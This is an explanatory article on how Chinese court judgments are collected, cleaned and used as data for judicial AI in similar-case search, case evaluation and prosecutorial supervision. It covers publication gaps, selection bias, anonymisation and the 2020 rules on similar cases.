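# Court Judgments as Data for Judicial AI in Similar-Case Search, Case Evaluation and Legal Supervision

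## Court judgments and their three uses

A court judgment is the written decision that ends a lawsuit or criminal trial. It usually gives the parties, their claims, the court's findings of fact, its reasons and its order. Lawyers have long read judgments one at a time, but over the past decade or so courts and prosecutors, above all in China, have also used software to process them in bulk for three purposes. The first is similar-case retrieval, which helps judges find decided cases that resemble a pending one in basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. The second is case evaluation, in which court managers check decided or pending cases for errors of law, procedure, wording or consistency. The third is legal supervision, in which Chinese prosecutors search judgments for signs that something went wrong, as part of their power to review the legality of acts by courts, police and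 other bodies and seek correction.

The three uses overlapped from the start. During the court reforms of 2014 to 2017, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, promoted a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that under this policy a ruling should be consistent with earlier rulings by the same court and the court above it, and with other cases of guiding significance. The Supreme People's Court hoped that artificial intelligence would make this practicable, and its stated aim was to supervise trials effectively. The same search that helps a judge find similar cases also shows a superior where the judge has departed from them.

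### One loan dispute, part by part

In an invented but ordinary case, Ms Li sends 100,000 yuan by bank transfer on 1 March 2024 to Mr Wang, a former colleague, who signs a note promising to repay it in a year with 6% interest. On 1 March 2025 Wang sends back 20,000 yuan by phone and nothing more, so Li sues. Under the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the written judgment must state the claim and the dispute, the facts and law the court relies on, its reasons, the outcome, who bears the costs, and the court and deadline for any appeal.

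The heading names Li and Wang. A judge searching for similar cases doesn't need the names, but the kind of party matters, since a loan between friends raises different questions from a loan by a finance company. For a prosecutor, the names may be the most useful words in the document. If Li turned out to be the plaintiff in two hundred loan suits, she would look more like an unlicensed moneylender than a friend. If the plaintiffs and defendants in a string of suits shared an address, the prosecutor would suspect sham litigation, in which people invent a dispute to obtain a court decision that harms someone else or the public.

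The claims come next. Li asks for 100,000 yuan and interest. Wang answers that the money was an investment in his restaurant, and that in any case he handed over another 10,000 yuan in cash on the day of the phone payment. These positions define the dispute, so a search program can use them to find other cases where one side had a signed note and the other called the money an investment. An evaluator compares the claims with the order at the end of the judgment, because a court that overlooks a claim, or grants more than the plaintiff asked for, gives the parties a ground for reopening the case.

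The court accepts the transfer, the note and the phone payment in its findings of fact but finds no proof of the cash. Retrieval relies heavily on this part, and so do programs that extract case elements, the legally relevant facts and issues in a case, such as the sum lent or a defence raised. Judges sometimes take facts from an older judgment. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) describes a dispute over a married couple's shared debt in which the court ran a similar-case search and then took into account facts and statements by the wife from two earlier suits before a different court. A prosecutor would search the same passages for identical notes or stories in supposedly unrelated cases. The passages contain only the court's account of the evidence.

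The reasons connect facts to law. Here the court holds that a signed note and a matching transfer prove a loan, and that a borrower who says he has repaid must prove it. A judge with the same legal question can use this reasoning, and an evaluator can check whether the cited articles are in force and whether the court dealt with the investment defence. The order requires Wang to pay 80,000 yuan with 6% interest from 1 March 2025. Comparing a few thousand such orders shows the usual result. Software can then issue a deviation alert, a warning that a decision or draft departs from a rule or from the usual result in similar cases. A prosecutor can also look for one-sided patterns, such as a lender who never loses before a particular judge.

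### Courts, procuratorates and the 2025 caseload

China has four levels of court: basic courts in counties and city districts, intermediate courts in prefectures and larger cities, high courts in the provinces, and the Supreme People's Court in Beijing. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国人民法院组织法* (2018), the statute on the organisation of the courts, gives them criminal, civil and administrative cases. In administrative cases, people challenge acts of government. A basic court would hear Li's suit. Wang would have 15 days to appeal to the intermediate court, whose judgment is final. If neither side appeals, the first judgment takes legal effect when that period ends.

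A retrial can reopen even a final judgment. The *Civil Procedure Law* lists thirteen grounds, among them new evidence, forged evidence, wrong application of law and corruption by the judge. The president of the court that gave the judgment can refer an error to the court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges. A higher court can retry the case itself or order a retrial, and a party can apply for a retrial, normally within six months.

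A party whose application fails can turn to a procuratorate, the Chinese term for a prosecution office. Procuratorates bring criminal charges and also exercise legal supervision, and their hierarchy parallels that of the courts, up to the Supreme People's Procuratorate. If a higher procuratorate lodges a protest against a final civil judgment, the court that receives it must order a retrial within 30 days. A procuratorate at the same level as the court that gave the judgment can only recommend a retrial or ask its superior to protest. Courts and procuratorates both answer to the people's congresses, and a Communist Party commission effectively controls court appointments.

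The caseload explains the demand for software. According to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual work report to the legislature, Chinese courts had 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases before them in 2025, 10.8% more than a year earlier, and closed 36.2 million. Of those, 22.3 million were civil and commercial, 10.5 million concerned enforcement, 1.56 million were criminal and about 740,000 were administrative. The total excludes disputes that mediators settled after the court had registered them. Loan contract disputes, including those over bank loans and private loans like Li's, were the largest group of civil disputes closed at first instance, at 4.79 million, more than twice the number over sales contracts.

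The same statistics show 21.7 million first-instance cases, against 1.84 million appeals and 363,000 petitions and applications for retrial. The Court treats the fall in appeals and petitions as a sign that more disputes end fairly at first instance, which may be true. But the figures also mean that no higher court has reviewed the great majority of first-instance outcomes, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the texts.

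### Who reads judgments, and how far they bind

Since 31 July 2020, judges have had to search for similar cases in several situations, for instance when no clear rule applies or when a case goes to the adjudication committee. The Supreme People's Court reports that court presidents and division heads read and checked 14.16 million cases in 2025. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026) lists 837 data models for legal supervision, which produced about 350,000 leads and 169,000 supervision cases in the year. Lawyers and litigants also search. Xu found that, over 17 months, litigants submitted similar cases or asked the court to look for them in 2,626 cases or series of linked cases. Researchers like Xu depend on what courts put online. Rules of the Supreme People's Court (2016) make publication the norm, with exceptions that include state secrets, crimes by minors and most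 mediated cases. The Court's position is that AI only assists and that the judge alone is responsible for a decision.

How much weight a similar case carries depends on the legal system. In common-law systems such as England's, a lower court must follow a binding precedent from a higher court, even if the judge has a good reason to decide otherwise. The code-based civil-law systems of continental Europe do not usually treat earlier decisions as law, although judges have reason to heed courts that can reverse them, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issues formally binding precedents. Chinese court rules long forbade judges to cite past decisions. That changed with guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and which lower courts must "consult and follow" when they decide similar ones. Judges may use other similar cases for reference.

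Much English-language scholarship describes guiding cases as binding in practice, on the theory that judges who ignore them risk reversal. Xu tested this on 10,105 judgments and found no appellate court that had expressly overturned a decision because the lower court failed to follow a guiding case. In 524 of the 622 cases or series in which litigants cited one, the court did not respond to the citation. Xu searched an incomplete database for explicit references, which cannot detect a guiding case's influence on judges who don't cite it, and notes language-based studies in which judges relied on guiding cases far more often than they cited them. Still, the finding means that software can flag a Chinese judgment for review when it departs from similar cases, but should not treat the departure as proof of legal error.

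### Language models, embeddings and labels

A large language model is a program that can summarise, compare and write text. It is trained mostly by predicting the next piece of text across a large collection, with a small adjustment to its internal numbers each time. Given the papers in Li's suit, it could list the disputed points or draft the reasons for the judgment. The draft can read smoothly and still misstate what is in the file.

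An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. A program computes the numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together, as neighbouring towns have similar map coordinates. Li's judgment would lie near other private loan cases even where one judge writes "IOU" and another "loan note", a match that a search for exact words would miss. But closeness reflects the content as a whole, so a judgment in which the borrower won by producing a receipt for the cash would lie very near Li's, even though the two differ in the sentence that decided the case.

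A label is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. In judgment prediction, a model estimates a case's outcome from a description of the case. To train it, developers pair the facts of many past cases with their outcomes and adjust the model until its answers match. The label in Li's case might be "lender wins", or 80,000 yuan. Judgments are very attractive as training data because their orders already contain the labels, so nobody has to write them by hand.

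### A decision and a correct decision

A judgment records what a court decided, which may differ from what happened and from what the law required. In the loan case, suppose Wang did hand over the 10,000 yuan in cash. The court was right to disregard it because he had no proof, but its finding would not match what happened. The court also misapplied the law. China's Civil Code puts a part-payment towards interest before principal unless the parties agreed otherwise, so 6,000 of the 20,000 yuan should have gone to the first year's interest. The label taken from the judgment is 80,000 yuan, but the court should have ordered 86,000 on the facts it found. If Wang also paid the cash, he owed 76,000.

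Retrials reveal some errors in judgments. The Supreme People's Procuratorate reports that procuratorates filed 10,555 protests and retrial recommendations against final civil judgments in 2025. Courts dealt with 9,175, of which 90.7% ended in a changed judgment, a remand, mediation or a settlement. The Supreme People's Court counts only protests, but includes all kinds of cases, and reports 8,728 for the year, with 3,992 changed judgments. Neither set of figures gives an error rate for judgments in general, because prosecutors choose cases they think were wrongly decided.

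An error can also last a long time and survive several courts. In 2004 a court convicted a man surnamed Che and two others over the rape and murder of a girl, and Che received a suspended death sentence. DNA from the victim's clothing and from underwear at the scene later excluded all three. Prosecutors protested in June 2024, and a court acquitted them in September 2025. For 21 years the judgment on file was a murder conviction. In a Beijing case, two guardians sold the home of an elderly woman who lacked legal capacity, and the buyer sued to have the contract declared valid. He won at first instance and on appeal, and the court refused her family a retrial. Prosecutors then found that much of the money had not gone to her care and protested, and a court rejected the buyer's claims in May 2025. A label taken from the appeal judgment would have been no more reliable than one from the first-instance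 judgment.

In sham litigation, the litigants supply the false account, sometimes with help from people inside the judicial system. The Supreme People's Procuratorate describes dealers who bought mortgaged or idle cars cheaply, corrupted judicial staff and brought fictitious suits to transfer the vehicles without their owners' knowledge. Prosecutors in four provinces traced 4,720 illegal transfers, had 101 sham suits corrected and opened investigations into seven judicial officials. A successful fictitious suit produces a court document in proper form, which may be worded no differently from one in an honest case.

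## Building the collection of judgments

A judgment can hide the fact that the suit was a sham, so a useful collection has to contain more than the texts. Its builder obtains the texts, removes personal data, splits each text into parts, extracts the case elements and records what later courts did with the decision. The choice of source matters most, because no later step can restore a judgment missing from the source.

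### Three Chinese sources

Outsiders usually start with China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public website. Courts at every level have had to post there since January 2014, and by July 2026 it held more than 166 million judgments, according to *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang). Anyone who registers a phone number can read them, but copying them in bulk is much harder. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes a cap of 600 results per search, daily download limits and technology that blocks automated copying. Many commercial sites that had copied the texts went offline in 2021, and some of those that remain omit case numbers and the names of courts and judges.

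Court staff also have an internal national judgment database, which opened on the courts' closed network in January 2024. According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Launches Nationwide Judgments Database for Court Staff* (2024), courts upload the final, stamped version served on the parties, so a collection built from it uses the court's own text rather than one edited for the web. The database covers judgments, rulings, settlement statements and decisions finalised since 1 January 2021, but excludes classified and sensitive cases.

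The Supreme People's Court wants the internal database mainly for bulk analysis. Its officials expect to find series of sham lawsuits, or lawyers who keep winning before a particular judge. In a question-and-answer text, translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), the Court concedes that the documents lack keywords and summaries, which makes them awkward to use for a judge looking for a similar case.

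The Court built the People's Court Case Library for that judge. It opened to the public in February 2024 with 3,711 cases, and China IP Law Update reports that judges must search it when they hear a case. By early 2026 it held more than 5,300 cases, which the Supreme People's Court says cover all common crimes and types of civil claim. The Court reviews and approves each one. Some are guiding cases. The rest are "reference cases", which are edited and rank below guiding cases but above all other kinds, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*.

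The Library is useful for finding a sound answer to a legal question. It can't show how often borrowers win or what sentence is usual, because the Court picked the cases for their value as examples. In 2025 alone, courts closed about 6,800 cases for every case in the Library. Its edited texts are also tidier than the files a judge receives, so a program that learned only from them would be poorly prepared for ordinary work. A builder can combine sources. For example, Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's courts trained their drafting model on judgments from both China Judgments Online and the Library, along with statutes and legal scholarship.

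### Uploads from 2020 to 2025

Courts added far fewer judgments to China Judgments Online each year after 2020, and the recovery since 2023 has been partial.

| Year | Judgments uploaded (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0–5.1 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

The range for 2023 reflects two counts of posted judgments, 5.11 million in the Supreme People's Court statement of 22 December and 5.03 million in Yicai. The Court reported 45.27 million closed cases for that year, so courts posted about one judgment for every nine cases closed, compared with about three for every ten in 2025. The share rose partly because the Court excluded disputes settled by early mediation from its 2025 caseload.

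The Court gave three reasons for the fall. It said the website was hard to search and its judgments applied the law inconsistently. It also said publication harmed litigants, because employers turned away people who had sued over labour disputes and companies lost loans and bids. Finally, it objected to businesses copying the texts in bulk, some of them for extortion or to sell personal information. From July 2021, courts therefore screened documents for risk before posting them.

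The harm to litigants is a serious reason for posting fewer judgments, but the complaint about searching is a weak one, because withholding some documents adds no keywords to the rest, and the internal database has the same defect. Law professors at Tsinghua University publicly called for renewed access in late 2023. China Daily's *Courts reform 'can help educate public'* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the Court's president, Zhang Jun, said all rulings that could educate the public or promote the rule of law should go online. By early March courts had posted 2.16 million rulings, according to China Daily, more than twice as many as in the same weeks of 2023.

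The quality of the postings also slipped. Courts in several regions had begun to replace the names of judges and clerks with "XXX" and to black out case numbers, without which a judgment is very hard to match to its appeal. The Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop in January 2026, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

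### Which judgments are missing

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare the number of documents a court posts with its own count of its cases. *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) did this for Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people. It compared 286,101 documents with the 685,890 cases that internal statistics recorded for 2014 and found a disclosure rate of about 41%, with individual courts ranging from 14% to 83%. In a sample of 55 Henan courts, the average had risen to 54% by 2016, but individual courts still ranged from 26% to 93%. These rates are upper limits because one case can produce several documents, and one county court posted 9% more documents than it had cases.

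Mediation explains some of the Henan gap, since courts need not post mediated settlements. Leaving those cases out raises the 2014 average to 52% and widens the differences between courts. Local wealth explained none of the variation. The researchers attribute much of it to how carefully each court followed the rules, and divorce cases are their best evidence. Courts that posted a large share of their cases also posted more divorce judgments, and some continued after the Supreme People's Court prohibited it in 2016. Deliberate suppression is harder to document. Courts are supposed to publish a reason for each judgment they withhold, but in 2,472 such notices the researchers found only three in which a court called a case unsuitable for publication or admitted to withholding a collective dispute.

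In *Mass Publicity of Chinese Court Decisions*, Tang and Liu studied more than 40 million decisions from 2008 to 2016 and found that authority played the decisive part in the differences between provinces, while market development played a limited one.

Few courts publish usable totals, so Wu and Yang estimate them from case numbers. Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in sequence every year. Wartime statisticians estimated German tank production in a similar way, from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a division has published *k* judgments and the highest case number among them is *m*, the estimated total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. A criminal division with 50 published judgments, the highest numbered 408, would have had about 415 cases and published 12% of them.

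Wu and Yang checked their estimates against 110 known totals. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. For 2013 to 2018, courts published roughly 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases, with higher rates in many coastal provinces than in the west. The formula assumes that the published case numbers are scattered at random through the year. If a court stopped posting judgments in October, the formula would underestimate its caseload and overestimate the share it published.

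Judgments can also disappear after publication. Liebman, Stern and their colleagues had kept a copy of the 42 million judgments that courts made public between January 2014 and September 2018, so they could see which were missing. Between August 2020 and July 2021, the number of criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 on the website fell by 633,153, or 9%, while the number of civil judgments rose slightly.

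The researchers' copy held 23,044 judgments from 2015 for "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a broad public-order offence, and 4,152 for extortion, but the website no longer had any of either. Judgments from that year for counterfeiting trademarks were down by 44%. The researchers read a random sample of up to 50 judgments for each affected crime and found mostly routine cases. They infer that a few sensitive cases led officials to remove everything under the same heading. By mid-2022 the website had more criminal documents in total, mainly because courts had posted appeals and changes of sentence, but first-instance judgments were still slowly disappearing. A sentencing tool trained on the 2021 website would have had almost no examples of picking quarrels, an offence that had produced more than 20,000 published judgments a year.

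Missing cases reduce a prediction's accuracy most when their outcomes differ from those of the published cases. *Authoritarian transparency* (Liu, Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared court postings with the lawsuits that listed companies must disclose to investors. Courts had failed to publish more than 60% of the judgments. They were more likely to withhold a judgment when the company was state-owned or was the defendant in its home court. Those are the cases where one would most suspect favouritism, so the published judgments probably give a poor picture of how such companies fare.

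### What selective publication does to a win rate

Suppose that claimants win 80% of 700 routine cases and 40% of 300 sensitive ones. They win 680 of the 1,000 cases, so the true win rate is 68%. If the courts publish 90% of the routine cases and 20% of the sensitive ones, the collection holds 630 routine cases with 504 wins and 60 sensitive cases with 24 wins. Its win rate is 528 out of 690, or 76.5%.

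If a court based its deviation alerts on this collection, it would treat 76.5% as normal. A judge who mostly hears sensitive cases would then look hostile to claimants even when deciding exactly as colleagues do. Testing the software on published cases would not reveal the mistake, because the same kinds of cases are missing from the test data.

A builder who knows the publication rates can easily correct for them by counting each published routine case as 1/0.9 cases and each published sensitive case as 1/0.2. This recovers the original 700 routine and 300 sensitive cases and the win rate of 68%. But it works only if the published cases in each group resemble the unpublished ones. If the 60 published sensitive cases instead consist of 40 claimant wins and 20 losses, because courts prefer to withhold the losses, the same weights give 560 + 200 wins, or 76%, still well above the true 68%.

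Estimates of how many cases are missing, like those of Wu and Yang, can supply the weights, but they can't show who won those cases. The Henan researchers recommend a cruder method that doesn't require knowing who won. In the original example, 310 cases are unpublished. If claimants lost all of them, the win rate is 52.8%, and if they won all of them, it is 83.8%. The range is wide, but it accurately reflects what the 690 published judgments can establish. Researchers can also work with the few courts that publish nearly everything, though the results may not hold elsewhere.

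### Names and re-identification

Chinese publication rules leave many names in place. The Supreme People's Court's 2016 rules require courts to hide the names of minors, of parties to family and inheritance disputes, and of victims and witnesses in criminal cases, usually by keeping the surname and replacing the given name. Courts must also delete home addresses, identity numbers, bank accounts and health details. In an ordinary loan case, both parties' names stay, so an employer or a bank can find them. The Henan researchers also found that courts often failed to remove names where the rules required it, especially in divorce judgments from before 2016.

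For similar-case search, every name can be replaced with a role, such as "lender" or "borrower". Roles are not enough for a prosecutor looking for repeat plaintiffs, who needs each person to have the same code across all cases, with the key to the codes held separately. Assigning these codes is difficult when names are common. Two hundred suits filed by a "Wang Wei" may involve two hundred different people, and before publishing judgments, courts delete the identity numbers that would tell them apart.

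Removing names doesn't make a judgment anonymous. Anyone who knew Wang could recognise the case from the date of Li's transfer, the sum, the town and the restaurant. In Switzerland, where courts publish most decisions without names, Vokinger and Mühlematter (2019) identified the parties in 84% of the anonymised judgments about medicines they studied by linking them to public databases, without using a language model.

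*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could identify people in anonymized rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and in Wikipedia articles with the names masked. The models identified many of the people in the Wikipedia articles, and larger models did better, but even the best did poorly on the court rulings, partly because the training data contained little about ordinary litigants. These results offer little reassurance now, because models have improved a great deal since 2023. A model that can search the web could also identify a litigant who is missing from its training data by finding the same kind of matching record that the earlier Swiss study used.

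Blurring the details also makes the judgments less useful as data. Without the sums and dates, no program can check the interest in Li's case. Shifting every date by the same number of months keeps the intervals intact, but the legal ceiling on private-loan interest has changed over the years, so a shifted loan may fall under the wrong ceiling. Courts that keep the full text inside their own network and release only the finished tool avoid part of this trade-off.

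### Terms of bulk analysis in other countries

The UK National Archives publishes judgments from England and Wales on its Find Case Law website, under a licence that lets anyone copy and republish them. The licence does not cover computational analysis, so a company or university that wants to run software across the whole collection must apply for separate permission and explain what it plans to do. The Archives can therefore refuse a project without withholding any judgment from readers.

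France controls the release of judgments mainly by editing their text. A 2016 law committed the courts to releasing their decisions as open data. Before release, the courts remove the names of private individuals, and they can hide other details that would endanger someone's safety or privacy. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, distributes decisions through a service called Judilibre, where programs can download them in bulk under an open licence, but French law forbids using them to profile individual judges.

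Apart from its rules on what courts may post, China mostly controls access to judgments, through download limits and blocks on copying. The Supreme People's Court has also promised to question companies that misuse the data. Unlike in London, developers in China can't apply for the whole collection on stated terms, so researchers work from copies they made earlier. The French model is the easiest for developers, but it depends on removing personal details well, and an open release is almost impossible to recall once someone finds a better way to re-identify people.

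### From text to case record

A program that splits judgments into parts relies on the parts coming in a fixed sequence. The Henan team spent 18 months collecting its documents and writing software that could tell the parts apart. Set phrases also help, since in Chinese judgments the reasons usually begin with "this court holds" and the court's order with "the judgment is as follows".

The same phrases cause mistakes. An appeal judgment often retells the first court's decision, including what that court "held", and a program that doesn't separate the two will record the lower court's reasons as the appeal court's. If part of the order ends up among the facts, a model meant to predict the outcome will have the answer in its input, a fault known as label leakage. Even simple fields contain errors. In the Henan collection, 16,378 documents had no date or an impossible one, such as 2022 in a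 set that ended in 2015.

Extracting case elements requires more judgment. A program might record the principal, the interest rate, the signed note, the transfer and the two defences from Li's suit. The cash payment is harder to record because Wang alleged it but the court found no proof. That differs from both a payment the court accepted and a case in which nobody mentioned cash. A yes-or-no field can't separate these three situations, so the record needs at least "alleged", "found" and "rejected", with a pointer to the sentence that supports each entry.

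Language models can now fill in such records without hand-written rules for every phrase, but small error rates add up. If a program gets each element right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of twenty elements right in only 67% of cases. A good safeguard is to check a random sample by hand against the full judgments. The sample should include appeals and unusual disputes, where programs tend to fail.

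The program may also accurately copy an error in a judgment. Sixth Tone (2020) reported a legal blogger's accusation that at least 20 courts had cited a Supreme People's Court opinion that did not exist. A builder can catch such errors by checking every citation against an official list of laws and opinions, and should mark them without correcting the judgment, since the text is evidence of what the court wrote. These checks matter more as more judgments include AI-written passages.

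### Corrections and reversals

The builder then has to link each first-instance judgment to any appeal, any retrial and any later ruling that corrects a slip in the text, so that one record covers one dispute. Otherwise a model learns from both a reversed judgment and the judgment that reversed it, as separate records. The links usually come from case numbers, because an appeal or retrial judgment normally cites the decision under review, so blacked-out numbers make linking much harder. The work should become easier inside the courts, since the Supreme People's Court is moving them from separate local systems onto one national platform.

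Since 2016, courts may post a first-instance judgment only after any appeal has ended, and must then post it together with the appeal decision. Before that the rule was unclear, so a judgment from 2014 may have gone online while an appeal was still pending. Some judgments also seem never to be posted because courts must wait for appeals to end. In 2014, Henan's intermediate courts posted documents for 56% of their cases and its basic courts for 40%. The Henan researchers suspect that some lower-court judges never learn that an appeal has ended.

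Retrials have no such end point. According to the Supreme People's Court, courts acquitted 116 wrongly convicted people on retrial in 2021 and 39 in 2025, sometimes long after the conviction had entered every copy of the data. The builder therefore needs to update the collection regularly and record the date each judgment was last checked. The builder can then label a judgment "no reversal known by June 2026" rather than "final", which may turn out to be wrong.

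Deciding whether to keep judgments that have been deleted from the website is harder, because the website gives no reason for a removal. The court may have been protecting a litigant, or it may have withdrawn all judgments on a type of crime. Keeping the text preserves the evidence but can prolong harm to a person who asked for privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep the case number, court, date and type of case, note that the judgment was removed, and restrict access to the full text, so that the builder can still count the missing judgments.

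## Deciding which cases count as similar

Even with a complete and well-linked collection, a judge needs a rule for choosing which judgments to compare with the case at hand. China's Supreme People's Court addressed similar cases in documents from 2017 and 2018 but did not define the term. According to Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020), this left the judiciary divided. The Court defined the term in its Guiding Opinions on similar-case search, which it issued on 27 July 2020 and which took effect on 31 July.

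### The 2020 Guiding Opinions

Under Article 1, a similar case resembles the pending one in its basic facts, disputed issues, questions of law "etc.", and its judgment has taken legal effect. A first-instance judgment under appeal therefore doesn't count. The article doesn't specify whether a case must match on all three points or only one, because the Chinese text lists them without "and" or "or". The Library of Congress' *China* (2020), an English summary, puts "or" before the last point, while Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* keeps the "etc." The Court's older test for guiding cases is stricter, because it requires both similar basic facts and a similar application of law.

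Judges must search for similar cases when they propose to send a case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, when the legal rule is unclear or courts apply it differently, when a court president or division head asks for a search, and in any other case that needs one. Wang and Sun (2020), in *Commentary on Supreme Court's Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases*, read this list as sparing judges the work in routine cases. In December 2019, Beijing's high court had required a search in every ordinary civil case. Xu thinks searching soon became a normal part of the job anyway, because the last category is open-ended and internal supervision is broad.

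The judge in charge is responsible for the accuracy of the search, though an assistant or an intern often runs it. In *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, Yuan describes running such searches as a student in three courts between 2018 and 2022. Yuan filtered mostly by cause of action, the legal category under which a court files a suit, and then went straight to the standard phrase that introduces the court's reasoning.

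The Court also set the order in which judges search. They may stop once they find a similar case at one level, and they give priority to cases from the past three years, except for guiding cases. China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) summarises an article in which two of the Court's judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, graded the force of each kind of case.

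| Order | Kind of case | Force, according to Liu and Hu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases | Obvious |
| 2 | "Typical cases", which the Supreme People's Court edits and publishes as examples, and its own judgments | Strong but implicit |
| 3 | Reference cases and judgments of the province's high court | Strong but implicit |
| 4 | Judgments of the next court up and of the court itself | Weak and implicit |

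The implicit force comes from higher courts' power to review lower ones, so the bottom row looks too low. Basic courts hear most cases, and their appeals usually end in the intermediate court, so a basic-court judge has more reason to worry about reversal by that court than by a high court. According to Xu, one basic-court judge wrote that an intermediate court's earlier decision had "weak, latent binding force" on him. Sixth Tone also points out that the Opinions don't resolve a conflict between a four-year-old high-court judgment and a newer one from an intermediate court.

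When a search is compulsory, the judge records who searched, when, on which platform and by what method, along with the results and how the court used them. The parties can't see the part of the file that holds this record. A litigant who wants to know whether the judge searched properly can only cite a case and wait for an answer. If the litigant cites a guiding case, the court must state in its reasons whether it followed the case and why. For any other case, the judge may answer in the judgment or by other means, such as orally at the hearing. The Supreme People's Court Monitor predicted that most judges would prefer to answer orally because it exposes them to less risk.

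Judges have rarely answered in writing when litigants submitted similar cases or asked for a search. Xu found no response in the judgment in 2,458 of 2,626 such cases or series. The judge may still have answered in the courtroom, and one intermediate court pointed out that a search may have taken place even if the judgment doesn't mention it. Ignoring a cited guiding case does break the rules, but higher courts have mostly tolerated it. One called it a "minor defect", and Xu found only a couple of cases, both linked to the high court of Liaoning province, in which a lower court's failure to respond led to a new trial. Appellate courts have used firmer language when they sent a case back because the lower court had not searched at all.

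### The 2021 measures and the Case Library rules

On 30 November 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued further measures that apply only to its own cases. They expanded the list of situations that call for a search to nine, which now included sensitive cases, group disputes that might affect social stability, allegations that the judge had broken the law, and protests from the Supreme People's Procuratorate. If a party cites a guiding case or a Supreme People's Court judgment, the panel of judges must discuss whether it is similar to the case at hand.

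Under the measures, a panel that wants to depart from a guiding case or from the Court's own judgments in similar cases, or to set a new standard, should propose taking the case to a meeting of the division's specialised judges. If the court president or division head notices the departure, they can convene the meeting themselves. Yuan found that these bodies were generally very cautious about approving a departure.

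The rules for the People's Court Case Library, which the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 May 2024, apply to every court. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* translates the main articles. The rules require judges to search the Library in every case, whereas the 2020 rules required a search only in a limited list of cases. Judges may draw on a Library case's reasoning but may not cite the case as the legal basis of the judgment. If a prosecutor or party relies on a Library case, the court must respond in its written reasons, which it previously had to do only for guiding cases. A judge's use of the Library also counts in performance evaluation.

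The same rules normally allow no more than two reference cases on any one legal issue. That keeps the Library free of contradictions, but it also keeps judges from seeing how the result changes with the facts. In 2024, Finder asked a small, informal sample of experienced judges about the Library for *Update on the People’s Court Case Database*. Several said there were too few cases in any one area to compare, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts. In *论"人民法院案例库"应用中的案件事实相似性判断*, Zhang (2024) proposes a trial in which the Library would attach the underlying documents.

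The labels are confusing too. In the 2020 order, a "reference case" came from a provincial high court, while in the Library it is a case approved by the Supreme People's Court, which ranks higher. Cao (2026), in *The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System*, attributes mistaken citations to inconsistent naming. Xu collected 4,794 judgments that mentioned guiding cases but excluded 3,755 of them, mostly because the litigants had cited some other kind of case under that name.

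Guiding cases can also lose their authority. In August 2026 the Supreme People's Court told courts to stop following guiding cases 123, 136, 139 and 204, citing the new Ecological and Environmental Code among other laws. The judgments that had followed them remain valid. A program that treats every valid judgment as a good example would keep recommending those judgments, so the collection needs a separate field for withdrawn authority.

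### Why resemblance needs a legal standard

A judge who applies a statute reaches a result from a rule and the facts. Huang and Zhang (2013), in *案例指导制度下的法律推理及其规则*, argue that a guiding case adds another premise, and most of the argument is then about whether the guiding case and the case at hand are the same. The wording of the judgments is not enough to decide this.

A hypothetical suit by a Ms Chen resembles the case of Li's loan to Wang in the first section. Chen also sent 100,000 yuan by bank transfer, and her borrower, Mr Zhou, also signed a note at 6%. But Zhou says Chen was running a card game and lent him the money to play, and that he lost it to her partner the same night. Chinese courts don't enforce gambling debts, and a private loan is void if the lender knew the borrower wanted the money for something illegal. The two judgments could be almost identical except for one sentence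 about where the money went.

In a third suit, a man sues for the price of a car. The buyer signed the contract but says that no car was ever delivered and that the price was the amount he had lost at mah-jong. This judgment would share few words with Chen's, but in both cases the court must decide whether a signed document hides a gambling debt. Yuan encountered a real example of this problem with asset managers. A search on their duties to clients has to use the Civil Code's category of commission contracts, although the reasoning probably comes from the law of trusts.

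The 2020 definition works for Chen's case only if the judge reads it strictly. Li's case matches Chen's on the basic facts of a note and a transfer. The disputed issue differs, because Wang calls the money an investment and Zhou calls it a gambling stake. The law also differs, because Wang's case depends on proof and Zhou's on whether the contract is void. If one match is enough, Li's judgment counts as a similar case and Chen should win, but if all three must match, it does not count.

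Even under a strict reading, the judge has to search for similar cases before anyone has established whether there was a card game. Searching only cases in which courts found a gambling debt would assume that Zhou is telling the truth, and searching only ordinary loans would assume that he is lying. Suppose a collection holds 2,000 loan judgments with a note and a transfer, and lenders won 1,900 of them, or 95%. In 60 of the 2,000, the borrower alleged gambling, and lenders won 33 of those, or 55%. Chen's case belongs to both groups, but the smaller one is the better guide because it includes borrowers who proved the allegation and borrowers who didn't, and the judge can compare their evidence with Zhou's. An earlier case in which the borrower alleged gambling should therefore count as a match on the disputed issue, whatever the court found.

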